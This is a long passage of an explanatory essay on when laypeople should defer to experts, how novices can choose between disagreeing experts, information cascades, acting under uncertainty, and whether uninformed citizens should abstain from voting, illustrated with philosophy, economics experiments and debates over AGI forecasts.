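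Vaidya's complaint goes further, because he thinks critical thinking also includes looking at an issue from a particular point of view, such as by asking how a flat tax would affect people in different classes. Someone could find that an argument for the tax is valid and has true premises without ever asking this. The objection is fair, but many such questions have factual answers that experts know better than laypeople. An economist can usually estimate how much a flat tax would cost a poor household, but can't settle how much that cost should matter.

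### Understanding for yourself

A person who believes a theorem because a mathematician said so has a true belief but doesn't understand why the theorem is true. Huemer considers whether people might value something besides true belief, and replies that deferring also gives them reasonable beliefs and knowledge. His case is weakest on understanding, which he doesn't discuss. Grundmann agrees with him about deference, but accepts that people who always defer will never acquire understanding, and that a society where everyone always deferred would run out of experts.

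Grundmann's solution is to practise reasoning about a question without letting the results decide what you believe. An amateur mathematician can accept a theorem on an expert's word and then try to prove it. If the proof works, he understands why the theorem is true. If he seems to have disproved it, he goes on believing the theorem and looks for his mistake. He can also track how often he gets the accepted answer, which shows whether he is becoming an expert. Alexander similarly advises practising on questions that the experts have settled.

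This also answers most of Vaidya's worry that critical thinkers need practice. He adds that a novice can sometimes find a counterexample that a specialist has missed. That is a reason to raise it with the specialist, which the novice can do without being confident that it works. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) uses the AIDS activists of ACT-UP to show that people without credentials can successfully challenge experts on highly technical matters. But this probably takes a lot of organisation and hard work, and succeeds only on a narrow range of questions. By the time the activists succeeded, they were no longer laypeople on those questions.

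Deference can do harm that no individual notices. Worsnip mentions John Stuart Mill's argument that societies find the truth more reliably when some people challenge the accepted view. The nine experts illustrate one reason. If eight of them had deferred to the ninth, their majority would have been right only 70% of the time. So specialists should keep judging questions in their own field for themselves. This isn't a reason for the woman with the solvent to do the same, since toxicologists don't count her opinion when they look for a consensus. Worsnip also warns that because education is so unequally shared, telling people to defer often means telling poorer and marginalised people to defer to more privileged ones.

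Zagzebski thinks you can believe something on authority and still be autonomous, because people who govern themselves well use the best means of reaching their own goals. If you want the truth and conscientiously judge that someone else is more likely to find it, believing that person is your own decision. On her view, you give up autonomy only if you believe people without judging whether they deserve to be believed.

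### When Huemer would let you judge

Huemer allows two exceptions. One is a personal question that nobody has discussed publicly, such as whether to leave a job, because there is no expert view to adopt. The other is a question that would be easy for anyone who reasoned carefully, but that many experts have not reasoned about carefully, perhaps because they are biased. Intelligence may make the bias worse, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they already want to believe.

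Possible bias is a good reason to reject expert opinion only if there is evidence that the experts are worse placed to judge than ordinary people, including yourself. People who reject expert opinion rarely ask whether they are biased too. Hardwig accepts that laypeople can refuse to defer if an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is protecting colleagues. A smoker in 1954 had good reason to distrust scientists paid by tobacco companies, but that was a reason to listen to other scientists, and the smoker didn't need to assess the studies alone.

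A harder case is a country where the state controls a whole field. Stalin's government promoted Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet citizens who deferred to official biology would have believed him. Grundmann concedes that deference would not reliably protect people in such a situation, but he thinks laypeople who reasoned for themselves would be unlikely to spot the fraud either. Soviet citizens might still have had reason to suspend judgement if they knew that biologists could not safely disagree, which they could have known without understanding genetics.

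### Are there experts on right and wrong?

Huemer includes abortion and gun control among his examples and compares them to a medical diagnosis. Vaidya thinks the comparison fails because these disputes are partly about values. Researchers can find out whether countries with strict gun laws have fewer accidental deaths, but they can't find out in the same way how to weigh those deaths against the freedom to own a gun.

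He sees several difficulties with the idea of a moral expert. One is that an expert's verdict on a case should not depend on which case came before it. But when Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers moral scenarios in different orders, the order substantially affected their judgements, even among those with doctorates in ethics. So philosophers are less consistent than one might hope, though they may still judge better than other people.

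Laypeople also have trouble telling who the moral experts are. Clients can check an investment adviser by seeing whether they made money, and patients often learn whether a treatment worked. Michael Cholbi, whom Vaidya quotes, sees no straightforward way to check moral advice, even afterwards. Laypeople therefore can't rely on a track record, which is the main reason for trusting experts on other subjects.

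Vaidya concludes that Huemer's advice fails whether or not moral experts exist. If they do, they are mostly divided on controversial questions, so nearly everyone would have to suspend judgement about much of what they value. If they don't, the advice doesn't apply, because it tells people only how to respond to experts. The first result could be true even though many people would find it unbearable. The second objection is harder for Huemer to answer, because his case for suspending judgement depends on more knowledgeable people having tried and failed to reach a consensus.

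Alison Hills argued in 2009 that moral deference has a further fault, because acting well requires understanding why an act is right. Someone who gives up meat only because a trustworthy friend told her that eating it is wrong may be doing the right thing, but she lacks that understanding. Zagzebski agrees that testimony can't provide moral understanding, but thinks it can justify a moral belief. David Enoch (2014) defends moral deference because moral mistakes can harm other people. If you know that your friend judges moral questions better than you do, ignoring her puts others at risk for the sake of your own understanding.

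There is a political version of the dispute. Vaidya thinks a democracy should seek its citizens' assent to public policies, which requires them to understand the arguments and accept the policies for those reasons. Few policies could pass this test, because most people can't explain how even the policies they support would work. A less demanding version would ask citizens to judge a policy's aims for themselves and defer to experts on whether it would achieve them. (Whether someone who can do neither should vote is another question.)

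That division also limits what experts can claim. Worsnip notes that an economist may know which policies would increase national income most without being an expert on whether income matters more than equality. An economist who claims special authority on the second question is committing epistemic trespassing, which means passing judgement in a field where one lacks expertise. If toxicologists agree that two micrograms a litre would cause one extra case of illness in a million people, the woman with the solvent has good reason to believe them. If one of them adds that nobody should spend $400 on a filter to avoid a risk that small, she can still decide for herself whether to buy it.

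## How can someone choose experts without being one?

The woman with solvent in her water decides to believe the toxicologists, but the first two she finds disagree. One says two micrograms a litre is harmless, and the other says it could damage her kidneys over the years. She can't work out from the chemistry which of them is right, because that would take the expertise she is relying on them for.

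In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two experts more than the other without becoming an expert. He thinks a layperson's trust in experts needn't be blind, though Hardwig had described it that way. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

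Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose between experts: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record. Levy tests all five on disputes about climate change and COVID-19 in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He thinks people do use them, but that they rarely help when they are most needed.

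### Watching two experts argue

A novice can't check most of what experts say in an argument. If one toxicologist cites a study of a solvent's effects on rats' kidneys and the other replies that rats break the solvent down differently from people, the novice can't tell who is right. But the novice can see whether each expert answers the other's points. Goldman thinks that if one expert replies to every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. He puts less weight on speed and polish, because a well-coached witness has both.

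Levy argues that in long-running disputes, both sides seem to have good replies. A well-prepared professional advocate will usually look better in a debate than a real expert who is not used to debating. The argument over ivermectin supports Levy's point. Scott Alexander and Alexandros Marinos answered each other at great length, and a reader who only kept track of the replies would have learned little about the drug. A missing reply is more useful evidence. If an expert has had months to answer a serious objection in writing and hasn't, a non-expert has some reason for doubt.

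### Records that anyone can check

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence. Judging whether an expert was right seems to take expertise, but he argues that a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and easy to check later. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. A car owner who can't diagnose an engine can see that it runs again after the repair. Success is unlikely to be luck when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of all those available and the patient recovers faster than untreated patients do.

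Experts who prove themselves in this way can also vouch for others. If an astronomer has predicted many eclipses correctly, her students have probably learned her methods, and her opinion of other astronomers is worth having.

But a good record may not bear on the question at hand. Levy points out that if new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit them, not that the old ones needed replacing. Even afterwards, experts sometimes disagree about what happened. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but others have found that total death rates tend to fall in recessions. Levy adds that when a record is easy to judge, people have usually judged it already, so the dispute is over. If the solvent causes one extra illness in a million people, the woman will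 never be able to see for herself which toxicologist was right.

### Who pays, and who vouches

She can more easily find out who employs the two toxicologists. Goldman describes a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for reports funded by drug companies.

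Suppose 38 of every 100 drugs deserve an unfavourable report, and that company-funded researchers are never unfair to a good drug, since the company has every reason to avoid an unfavourable report. A favourable report from a company then raises the chance that the drug deserves it only from 62% to 65%, while an unfavourable one is certain to be deserved. The real gap between company-funded and other studies may not all be bias, since companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Still, the woman should take far more notice if the factory's own toxicologist says that the solvent is dangerous than if he says that it is safe.

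Checking experts' interests helps less when all of them have some. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do if all the experts may be biased, or if the novice can't tell which of them are. Climate sceptics, for instance, say that climate scientists need to please the people who award their grants. A common reply is that a scientist who refuted the consensus would become famous. Levy thinks this reply is weaker than it looks, because gathering such evidence would take years of funding and the help of many colleagues. He thinks climate scientists are less compromised than industry-funded sceptics, but that someone who doesn't already know this would find it hard to establish.

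Credentials have a similar limit. Goldman treats a degree as a sign that an expert satisfied the people who trained them. That rules out the man who has read one headline about chocolate, but in long disputes both sides usually have highly qualified people. Frederick Seitz ran R.J. Reynolds's research programme, and opponents of COVID-19 vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. The woman learns more by asking how many equally qualified people agree with each toxicologist.

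### When a second opinion counts

A novice who counts how many people agree with an expert also has to know how those people reached their view. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. The agreement of a thousand followers is no better evidence than the guru's word alone, just as a rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

He proves this with probabilities. Suppose the woman starts out thinking the solvent is as likely to be harmful as safe. A toxicologist who is right 70% of the time tells her it is harmful, so her credence in harm rises to 70%. A second toxicologist then agrees. How much this adds depends on how likely the second was to agree if the first was right, compared with how likely the second was to agree if the first was wrong.

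| How the second toxicologist decides | Agrees if his colleague is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Credence in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies her | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Copies her eight times in ten | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Checks her reasons and sometimes rejects them | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Runs his own study, as reliable as hers | 70% | 30% | 84% |

Someone who only sometimes copies adds no evidence either, as long as he is equally likely to copy a right answer and a wrong one. But experts can discuss a question and still add evidence. In the third row, the second toxicologist has heard all of his colleague's reasons, and his agreement still counts because he might have found a mistake. A small group of experts who reached their views separately can therefore outweigh a larger group who all follow the same leader.

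David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. It could fail, for example, if followers choose their leader well. If a hundred people each compare the records of several doctors and choose the same one, their choice is evidence that she is good, even if they then believe everything she says.

Levy has a more practical worry. Scientists have to rely on each other, often without checking. A biologist, for example, accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and ignores lines of research that her colleagues have abandoned. How much trust is healthy varies by field, and outsiders rarely know enough to judge, so sceptics can always dismiss a consensus as groupthink. The woman can at least look for rough signs of independence, such as whether studies by different teams with different funders have reached the same result.

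### How ten careful people can all be wrong

Experts can lose their independence without being lazy or servile. Suppose ten toxicologists judge in turn whether the solvent is harmful, which it is. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them.

By bad luck, the first two tests point to "safe", so the first two toxicologists say that the solvent is safe. The third toxicologist's test points to harm, but she can tell that the two earlier tests pointed to "safe". Two tests against one make it 70% likely that the solvent is safe, so she says "safe". The fourth toxicologist's test also points to harm, but he realises that she would have said "safe" whatever her test showed. He learns nothing from her verdict, so he has the same balance of evidence as she had, and he says "safe" too. The other six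 reason in the same way.

All ten experts have declared the solvent safe based on two tests. Economists call this an information cascade. If the other eight tests all pointed to harm, the combined results would favour harm by about 160 to 1.

The first two tests are both wrong 9% of the time. When they disagree, they cancel out, and the next two people are in the same position as the first two. This assumes that people trust their own test when the evidence is otherwise even. In the long run, about 16% of such queues settle on the wrong answer, however many people join. If a hundred toxicologists voted without hearing each other, the majority would almost never be wrong.

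The third toxicologist could have prevented the mistake by saying, "I think it's safe overall, but my own test pointed to harm." If the fourth had done the same, the fifth would have known of two tests on each side, and her own would have made it three to two for harm. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) recommends this habit in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, where he says that people who change their probability because of what others think should also say what it was before. Scientists do something similar when they publish their data, so cascades are a greater danger where people mostly share conclusions. An outsider who hears ten matching verdicts can ask how many tests they are based on.

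### Does trust have to come first?

Levy concludes that people can use the five kinds of evidence to extend the trust they already have, but not to check whether that trust is sound. People who accept mainstream climate science and people who reject it both check credentials, but they respect the credentials of different institutions. Judging whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether a source of funding has distorted the results, takes expertise that novices lack. Levy therefore thinks it is better to improve the signals people rely on than to teach them to judge experts. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, governments and trade associations found other ways to vouch for goods, and he would like something similar for information.

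Simpson and Handfield (2025) read Levy's book *Bad Beliefs* as claiming that it is rational to defer to apparent experts without question, and they object to that claim. Levy (2025) replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that his position does not require such deference.

Levy's argument is strong for the disputes he mostly discusses, in which one side is working hard to confuse people, but it is weaker elsewhere. A person who watches an eclipse arrive on time, or drives home in a repaired car, can tell that the astronomer or mechanic was right without first trusting an institution. Goldman can then extend that trust to the people those experts trained and recommend. The chain may be too long to reach experts on the solvent, but it gives some trust a foundation. Levy also accepts that reminding people to check an expert's funding or credentials is sometimes useful, and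 the woman will often be choosing between a toxicologist and someone who isn't one.

### Experts outside their field

She can also ask whether the expert knows how to answer her particular question. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud. The makers of vitamin C tablets funded his campaign.

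Pauling's case is an easy one. Ballantyne thinks epistemic trespassing is common because so many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. He calls these hybridized questions. Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Deciding whether a town should spend millions on removing a solvent from its water takes toxicology, engineering and economics, and a specialist in just one of these who answers confidently is probably trespassing.

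Trespassers, experts who judge questions outside their own field, have three possible defences. They can say the other field has nothing useful to add. This is reasonable for astrology, but it usually takes some knowledge of a field to know that it is worthless. They can say their own evidence settles the question, though it is then odd that the debate continues. Or they can say their skills carry over to the other field.

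Ballantyne doubts this last defence because of research on how people apply what they have learned. In one study, children in Brazil could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street, but couldn't solve similar problems on paper. In another, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. Skills do sometimes carry over between tasks that are much more alike than physics and philosophy. For example, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when an underwater target moved to a new depth.

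He advises people to learn the other field, limit their confident answers to narrower questions, or test their ideas on a colleague from that field. He objects to holding confident opinions about other people's subjects, but not to looking into them.

Critics think he is suspicious of too many experts who cross into other fields. Levy mentions Jamie Watson's point that there is nothing wrong with experts questioning the conclusions of a closely related field. For example, a haematologist in charge of a patient may refuse a bone marrow transplant that the patient's oncologist recommends because the patient is too malnourished for it. She knows more than the oncologist about the patient's overall health, though she doesn't claim to know more about cancer.

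In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley agree that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think a trespasser also needs to know how and to whom to defer, including when to be cautious about dissenting. People learn this through long experience in a field, so trespassers almost always lack it. This would explain how someone as able as Pauling could go so wrong.

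In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who decides the boundaries between fields. Ballantyne counts the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion, but Dawkins had made religion his main subject for at least a decade. Some of Smith's readers told him that many scholars of religion regard the philosophers as the trespassers. Experts mostly certify each other, so a group can remain the recognized experts on a subject without knowing much about it, which Smith calls squatting.

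Smith also thinks outsiders bring benefits that Ballantyne leaves out. In one study, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group had more original ideas for the other groups than for its own. This is a good reason to ask outsiders for suggestions, but an original idea can still be wrong. Both writers also rely heavily on examples they picked. Smith can answer the example of Pauling with that of John von Neumann, a mathematician who made important contributions to economics, but neither writer knows how often outsiders turn out to be right.

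### When the experts are wrong

Smith's best example of a useful trespasser is Zeynep Tufekci, who argued early in the COVID-19 pandemic that the public should wear masks, when the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were advising against it. Both agencies later changed their advice. Researchers still argue about how much masks reduce infection across a population, but the agencies had little basis for their early confidence.

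A layperson could have noticed some of this at the time. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told people to stop buying masks, saying that they didn't protect the public and that health workers needed them. Officials trying to save masks for hospitals have a motive to play down how well masks work. Health authorities in parts of East Asia were advising people to wear them, so there was no worldwide consensus. And there had been few good trials of masks among the general public, so the lack of evidence that they worked wasn't evidence that they didn't.

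These signs were good reasons to doubt the official advice, but not to believe the opposite of whatever officials said. Someone who learned from masks that health agencies are too cautious might have applied the lesson to ivermectin a year later and been wrong.

Smith also gives two academic examples. One is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, whose members cited each other, won Nobel Prizes and, in his view, gave bad advice during the 2008 financial crisis. Smith is an economist with a side in this argument, but other economists had been criticising the school for years, so a layperson who asked whether economists in general agreed would have found that they didn't. The other example is string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics. Smith says its supporters repeatedly promised that experiments would soon be able to test it. A layperson can see that the promised tests haven't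 happened without understanding the mathematics. That is a reason to doubt further promises, though it doesn't show that string theory is false.

### Whose forecast of advanced AI should a newcomer accept?

A person who wants to work on the risks of artificial intelligence has to plan without knowing when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some newcomers try to make their own forecast, and others adopt someone else's.

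In *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, Gregory Lewis argues for deferring to experts. He calls himself a "modesty radical", and thinks people should work out which groups of experts are most relevant to a question, decide how much weight to give each, and adopt the view they would hold in an ideal consensus. A newcomer has an obvious reason to agree, since the leading forecasters have spent thousands of hours on the question and know things that she doesn't. If she can't choose between six of them, she might as well pick one at random.

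But most of Goldman's evidence is scarce for AGI forecasts. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting AGI's arrival, because it can happen only once. The heads of AI companies have inside information, but they also have a motive to impress investors. Professors of machine learning know the technology, but many have thought little about when AGI will arrive. Professional forecasters have good records on other questions, but their skill may not carry over to this one. A newcomer who decides to defer still needs some grasp of the subject to weigh inside information against a good record. She also needs to know a forecaster's reasons to tell whether news should change the forecast.

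Benson-Tilsen is more concerned about what deference does to a group. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he says that people working on AI risk deferred too much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had drawn many of them into the field. Although he considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, he thinks this deference led the group to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. He also thought in late 2025 that the group's apparent consensus, that AGI was less than a decade away, was overconfident and partly an illusion.

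This complaint applies whether or not the forecast is right. Suppose five people each thought there was a 30% chance of AGI within ten years, then read the same forecaster and moved to 60%. A newcomer who hears "60%" from all five will think five people worked it out independently. If each had said "30% on my own, but 60% because I trust her", the newcomer would know that the 60% came from one forecaster and that all five had come up with a lower number themselves. Critics could then argue with the forecaster rather than with all five people.

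Benson-Tilsen asks people to admit that they are deferring to experts, rather than to stop deferring. In 2016, people asked him why he worked on decision theory, the study of rational choice. He wishes he had answered that it was mainly because Yudkowsky did. He also suggests that people say what would make them stop deferring, such as finding that the expert has made visible mistakes or has a history of plausible arguments that later failed.

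Wei Dai, who has debated these questions with Yudkowsky's circle for many years, objected in the comments that this was a poor example of unavoidable deference, because someone who plans to spend a career on AI risk can first become an expert on its main questions. Dai also thought Yudkowsky's mistakes were visible at the time, such as paying too little attention to the danger that his plan to build safe AI first would inspire others to race him. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take a whole career, and that he often tells newcomers to defer less. Another commenter took Dai to mean that people had deferred to the wrong person, not that they had deferred too much, but sided with Benson-Tilsen.

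Dai is right that newcomers to a field are not in the same position as the woman with the solvent. Toxicologists don't need her opinion, but people working on AI risk will soon rely on the newcomer's. A newcomer can plan her own life around the forecast she trusts most, make a separate estimate, and tell people which is which so that she doesn't mislead them. Her first estimate will probably be poor, but her estimates will improve with practice.

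She may not need to know when AGI will arrive. *Tools for deferring gracefully* points out that people can often settle a practical question without answering the harder one behind it. If she would choose the same training whether AGI was five years away or twenty, she can start now without deciding which forecast to believe.

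## What should someone do who must vote or act before understanding?

The woman with solvent in her water has to drink something tonight, whether or not she trusts the toxicologists. In 1877 the English mathematician William Clifford argued that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He described a shipowner who doubts that an old ship is fit to sail, talks himself out of his doubts because repairs are expensive, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe.

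William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, argued in an 1896 lecture, *The Will to Believe*, that some choices can't wait for enough evidence. These choices are live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both answers seem possible to the person making it, forced if putting it off amounts to picking a side, and momentous if the stakes are high or the chance won't come again. When a choice has all three features and the evidence can't settle it, James thought people may let their hopes decide what they believe. His main example was religious faith. He also thought that temperament decides whether people fear believing a falsehood more than missing a truth.

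Few hasty opinions meet James's conditions. The man who gave up chocolate had a live choice, but nothing forced him to decide, since he could have eaten a little less while he found out more. James recommended doubt on most scientific questions because people seldom have to answer them at once.

### Acting on an answer without believing it

James held that belief is measured by action, so forbidding people to believe something also forbids them to act as if it were true. But doctors often act as if something were true without believing it. Suppose a patient arrives with a high fever and a stiff neck, and her doctor thinks there is a 10% chance of bacterial meningitis. The test will take several hours, and if she has the disease, waiting that long for treatment raises her chance of dying by ten percentage points. A first dose of antibiotics seriously harms one patient in a thousand.

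Suppose a doctor is 90% confident that a patient doesn't have meningitis. Among 1,000 such patients, 100 have it, and giving all 1,000 antibiotics immediately saves ten lives and seriously harms one person. The doctor should therefore start the antibiotics, even though this patient probably doesn't need them. On these figures, treatment saves more people than it seriously harms whenever the chance of meningitis is above 1%. She would want to be much surer before a dangerous operation.

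The doctor is using meningitis as a working assumption. She still orders the test, and she will stop the drug if the result is negative. If she tells the next doctor on duty "she has meningitis," that doctor may stop looking for other causes. Saying "I'm treating her for meningitis until the test comes back" makes clear that the diagnosis is still uncertain.

Clifford thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities that don't justify belief, partly because acting is how they get better evidence. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this accepting a claim rather than believing it. In one of his examples, someone planning a building project assumes it will cost as much as the contractor's highest estimate, without believing that it will.

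James's argument is stronger where believing something helps make it true. Someone who believes new acquaintances like him will probably be warmer towards them, and so more likely to win their friendship. But believing a solvent is harmless doesn't make it so. The woman can drink bottled water for a month while she waits for answers, and still think the tap water is probably safe.

### When a guess is worse than no vote

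A voter, unlike the doctor, can abstain, because other people can decide without her. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether a damaged bridge is safe. One member is an engineer who is right 80% of the time. The other two know nothing about bridges and would be guessing.

In a committee of three that decides by majority vote, one member might be an engineer who is right 80% of the time, while the other two guess at random between two options. If both guessers abstain, the committee is right 80% of the time. If one votes, the guess agrees with the engineer half the time and changes nothing. Otherwise the vote is tied and a coin toss decides it, so the committee is right only 65% of the time overall. If both vote, the committee is also right 65% of the time. In 60% of cases the engineer is right and at least one guesser agrees, and in 5% the engineer is wrong and both guessers are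 right.

| How the other two members vote | Chance that the committee is right |
|---|---|
| Both abstain | 80% |
| One guesses, one abstains | 65% |
| Both guess | 65% |
| Both vote on opinions that are right 60% of the time | 74% |
| Both vote on opinions that are right two-thirds of the time | 80% |
| Both copy the engineer | 80% |

So even members with some insight can make the committee's decisions worse by voting. Two people who are each right 60% of the time should still leave the decision to the engineer.

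*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) proves a general version of this. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the company that wins an oil lease has often paid too much, since every other bidder thought the lease was worth less. Voters should ask what must be true if their vote decides the result, just as bidders should ask what must be true if theirs is the highest bid.

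In one of their examples, voters choose between keeping a policy and replacing it. Replacing it is better only if the new policy is cheap, and uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that it is expensive. At least one voter knows which it is. Suppose you are uninformed, the other uninformed voters abstain, and you vote to keep the policy. If the informed voters also vote to keep it, your vote changes nothing. If they vote to replace it, they know that the new policy is cheap, and your vote can only help defeat them. So you should abstain, even though you are 90% sure that keeping the policy is better.

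Leaving a decision to someone else makes sense only if they know more than you do. If all three committee members were right 60% of the time, they would be right 65% of the time by voting together and only 60% by leaving the decision to one of them. Joseph McMurray extended the model to large electorates in which some people know more about the question than others. In his *Aggregating Information by Voting* (2013), every citizen leans towards one side, but many do best to ignore their leaning and abstain. His *Information and Voting* (2009) showed that many non-experts should still vote, however many experts there are.

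Feddersen and Pesendorfer tried to explain why people already in the polling booth leave parts of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution. Voters can't simply have tired before reaching the amendment, because it came first on the ballot.

### Do people abstain when they should?

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) tested the theory on 56 Princeton students. The students voted in groups of seven on which of two jars the experimenters had picked. One jar held white and red balls, and the other held white and yellow ones. Each student privately drew one ball from the picked jar. A red or yellow ball identified the jar, while a white one gave no information. Only a quarter of the balls were coloured, but a student with a white ball could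 work out that at least one of the other six had an 82% chance of knowing the answer. Everyone earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

When the two jars were equally likely, students with white balls abstained 91% of the time. When one jar was slightly likelier (five chances in nine), they abstained only 73% of the time and voted for the likelier jar 20% of the time. In theory, they should always have abstained in both cases. In a harder version, a computer always cast four votes for the first jar. With the jars equally likely, students with white balls then voted for the second jar 77% of the time, almost exactly as the theory predicts. Although they didn't know which jar was right, they let the informed students decide by cancelling out the computer's votes.

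In two other experiments, people had to pay for information and could never be certain it was right. In *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (2017), Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues offered students in Mexico City a clue that pointed to the right jar two-thirds of the time. The clue cost between 1 and 100 points, and each member of the group earned 1,000 points if the group decided correctly. In *The curse of uninformed voting* (2013), Großer and Seebauer sold students in Cologne a clue that was right 75% of the time for 25 points, and a correct decision earned 200 points. In both experiments, people who had no clue should have abstained when the group decided by majority vote.

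| Experiment | Group size | Uninformed members who voted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbittar and colleagues | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| Elbittar and colleagues | 7 | 61% | 63% |
| Großer and Seebauer | 3 | 39% | 62% |
| Großer and Seebauer | 7 | 40% | 66% |

A student in Mexico City who bought a clue and decided alone would have been right 67% of the time, more often than the committees. In an earlier version of the paper, Elbittar and colleagues (2014) calculated that fully rational groups of three would be right 67% of the time and groups of seven 71%. The committees did worse partly because members guessed, but also because only a third of members bought a clue, fewer than the theory predicts. Many who rarely bought one voted anyway.

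Elbittar and colleagues estimated that about 40% of participants acted on hunches. These people felt that one jar was likelier and voted for it without paying to check, although a coin toss had picked the jar, so a hunch could not help. The estimate was between 41% and 45% in three versions of the experiment but only 10% in the fourth, where groups of seven had to be unanimous to choose one of the jars. It also depends on the assumption that anyone who keeps voting without checking probably has a hunch, but some of them may have had other reasons to vote.

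Großer and Seebauer suggest that some people may have voted to hide that they had not paid for a clue. The experimenters announced the number of votes after each round, so an abstention showed the group that somebody had not paid. People give pollsters opinions for a similar reason, to avoid looking ignorant. When Großer and Seebauer removed the uninformed votes from the count, the share of correct decisions rose by 3.4 percentage points in groups of three and 8.4 points in groups of seven.

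Uninformed people may also vote out of a sense of duty. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro ran an experiment that gave some people a free clue and others none. Among those who received no clue, 55% voted for one of the two candidates, although voting cost a little money and abstaining was free. When the ballot also had a "nil" box, 33% voted for a candidate and 21% ticked the box. The fall from 55% to 33% was statistically significant by one test but not by another. Ambrus and colleagues estimated that 45% of people feel they have failed in their duty unless they vote for a candidate. Elbittar and colleagues had tried to allow for duty by letting people cast a blank ballot, but that would not satisfy those people.

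People can also abstain too often. Ambrus and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Rebecca Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran in which some voters knew only slightly less than others. The group would have done best if everyone had voted, but many of the less informed voters abstained.

### Abstention in real elections

Better-informed people vote more. The swing voter's curse may explain this, but a simpler explanation is that people vote when they feel sure. Battaglini and colleagues describe David Lassen's study of a Copenhagen referendum in which residents of four of the city's fifteen districts received detailed information about the choices. Those residents were more likely to vote than others, and Lassen concluded that either explanation could account for this.

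The explanations differ on how people respond when others learn more. Better-informed neighbours give someone a reason to stop voting if she is trying to avoid the swing voter's curse, but not if she votes because she feels sure. McMurray (2025), in *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?*, looked for this pattern in surveys of Americans from nineteen presidential elections between 1948 and 2020, in which interviewers had rated each person's knowledge of politics on a five-point scale.

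People rated one point better informed were about 15 percentage points more likely to vote. But among people with the same rating, those in states with better-informed voters were less likely to vote. If a tenth of the voters in a person's state moved from a low rating to a high one, her own chance of voting would fall by 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Among people who had voted for president, the same change made them about 1.6 percentage points less likely to vote for Congress on the same ballot.

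McMurray concludes that voters partly trust each other to want the same things. A voter who thought everyone else had opposing interests would have no reason to leave the decision to them just because they knew more.

The surveys can't show that well-informed neighbours cause people to stay at home. Part of the pattern could come from the ratings. If interviewers in one state rated everyone generously in a particular year, a person they gave a 3 would know less than a person with a 3 elsewhere, and would be less likely to vote for that reason alone. McMurray found a similar pattern when he used education or age instead of the ratings, so the ratings are less likely to be the whole explanation.

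### Should uninformed citizens abstain?

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) that nobody has a duty to vote, but that people who do vote have a duty to vote well, and should abstain if they can't. He does not conclude from this that anyone should lose the right to vote. He accepts that a single careless vote almost never changes a result, but compares casting one to joining a large firing squad that is about to shoot an innocent child. Even though the child will die whether or not you fire, you should refuse to take part.

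The comparison works only if uninformed votes do harm together, which random guesses mostly don't. Suppose 10,000 informed voters choose the better of two policies 60% of the time, which gives it a lead of 2,000 votes. A million other people voting at random will overturn that lead only about 2% of the time, because their guesses nearly cancel out. But if an advertisement makes the million lean 51 to 49 towards the worse policy, they will favour that policy by 20,000 votes. If they lean 51 to 49 the other way, they will do more good than the informed voters. Brennan's case is therefore strongest when uninformed people share a mistake. Großer and Seebauer cite a 1996 study by Larry Bartels which found that uninformed voting had biased the results of US presidential elections.

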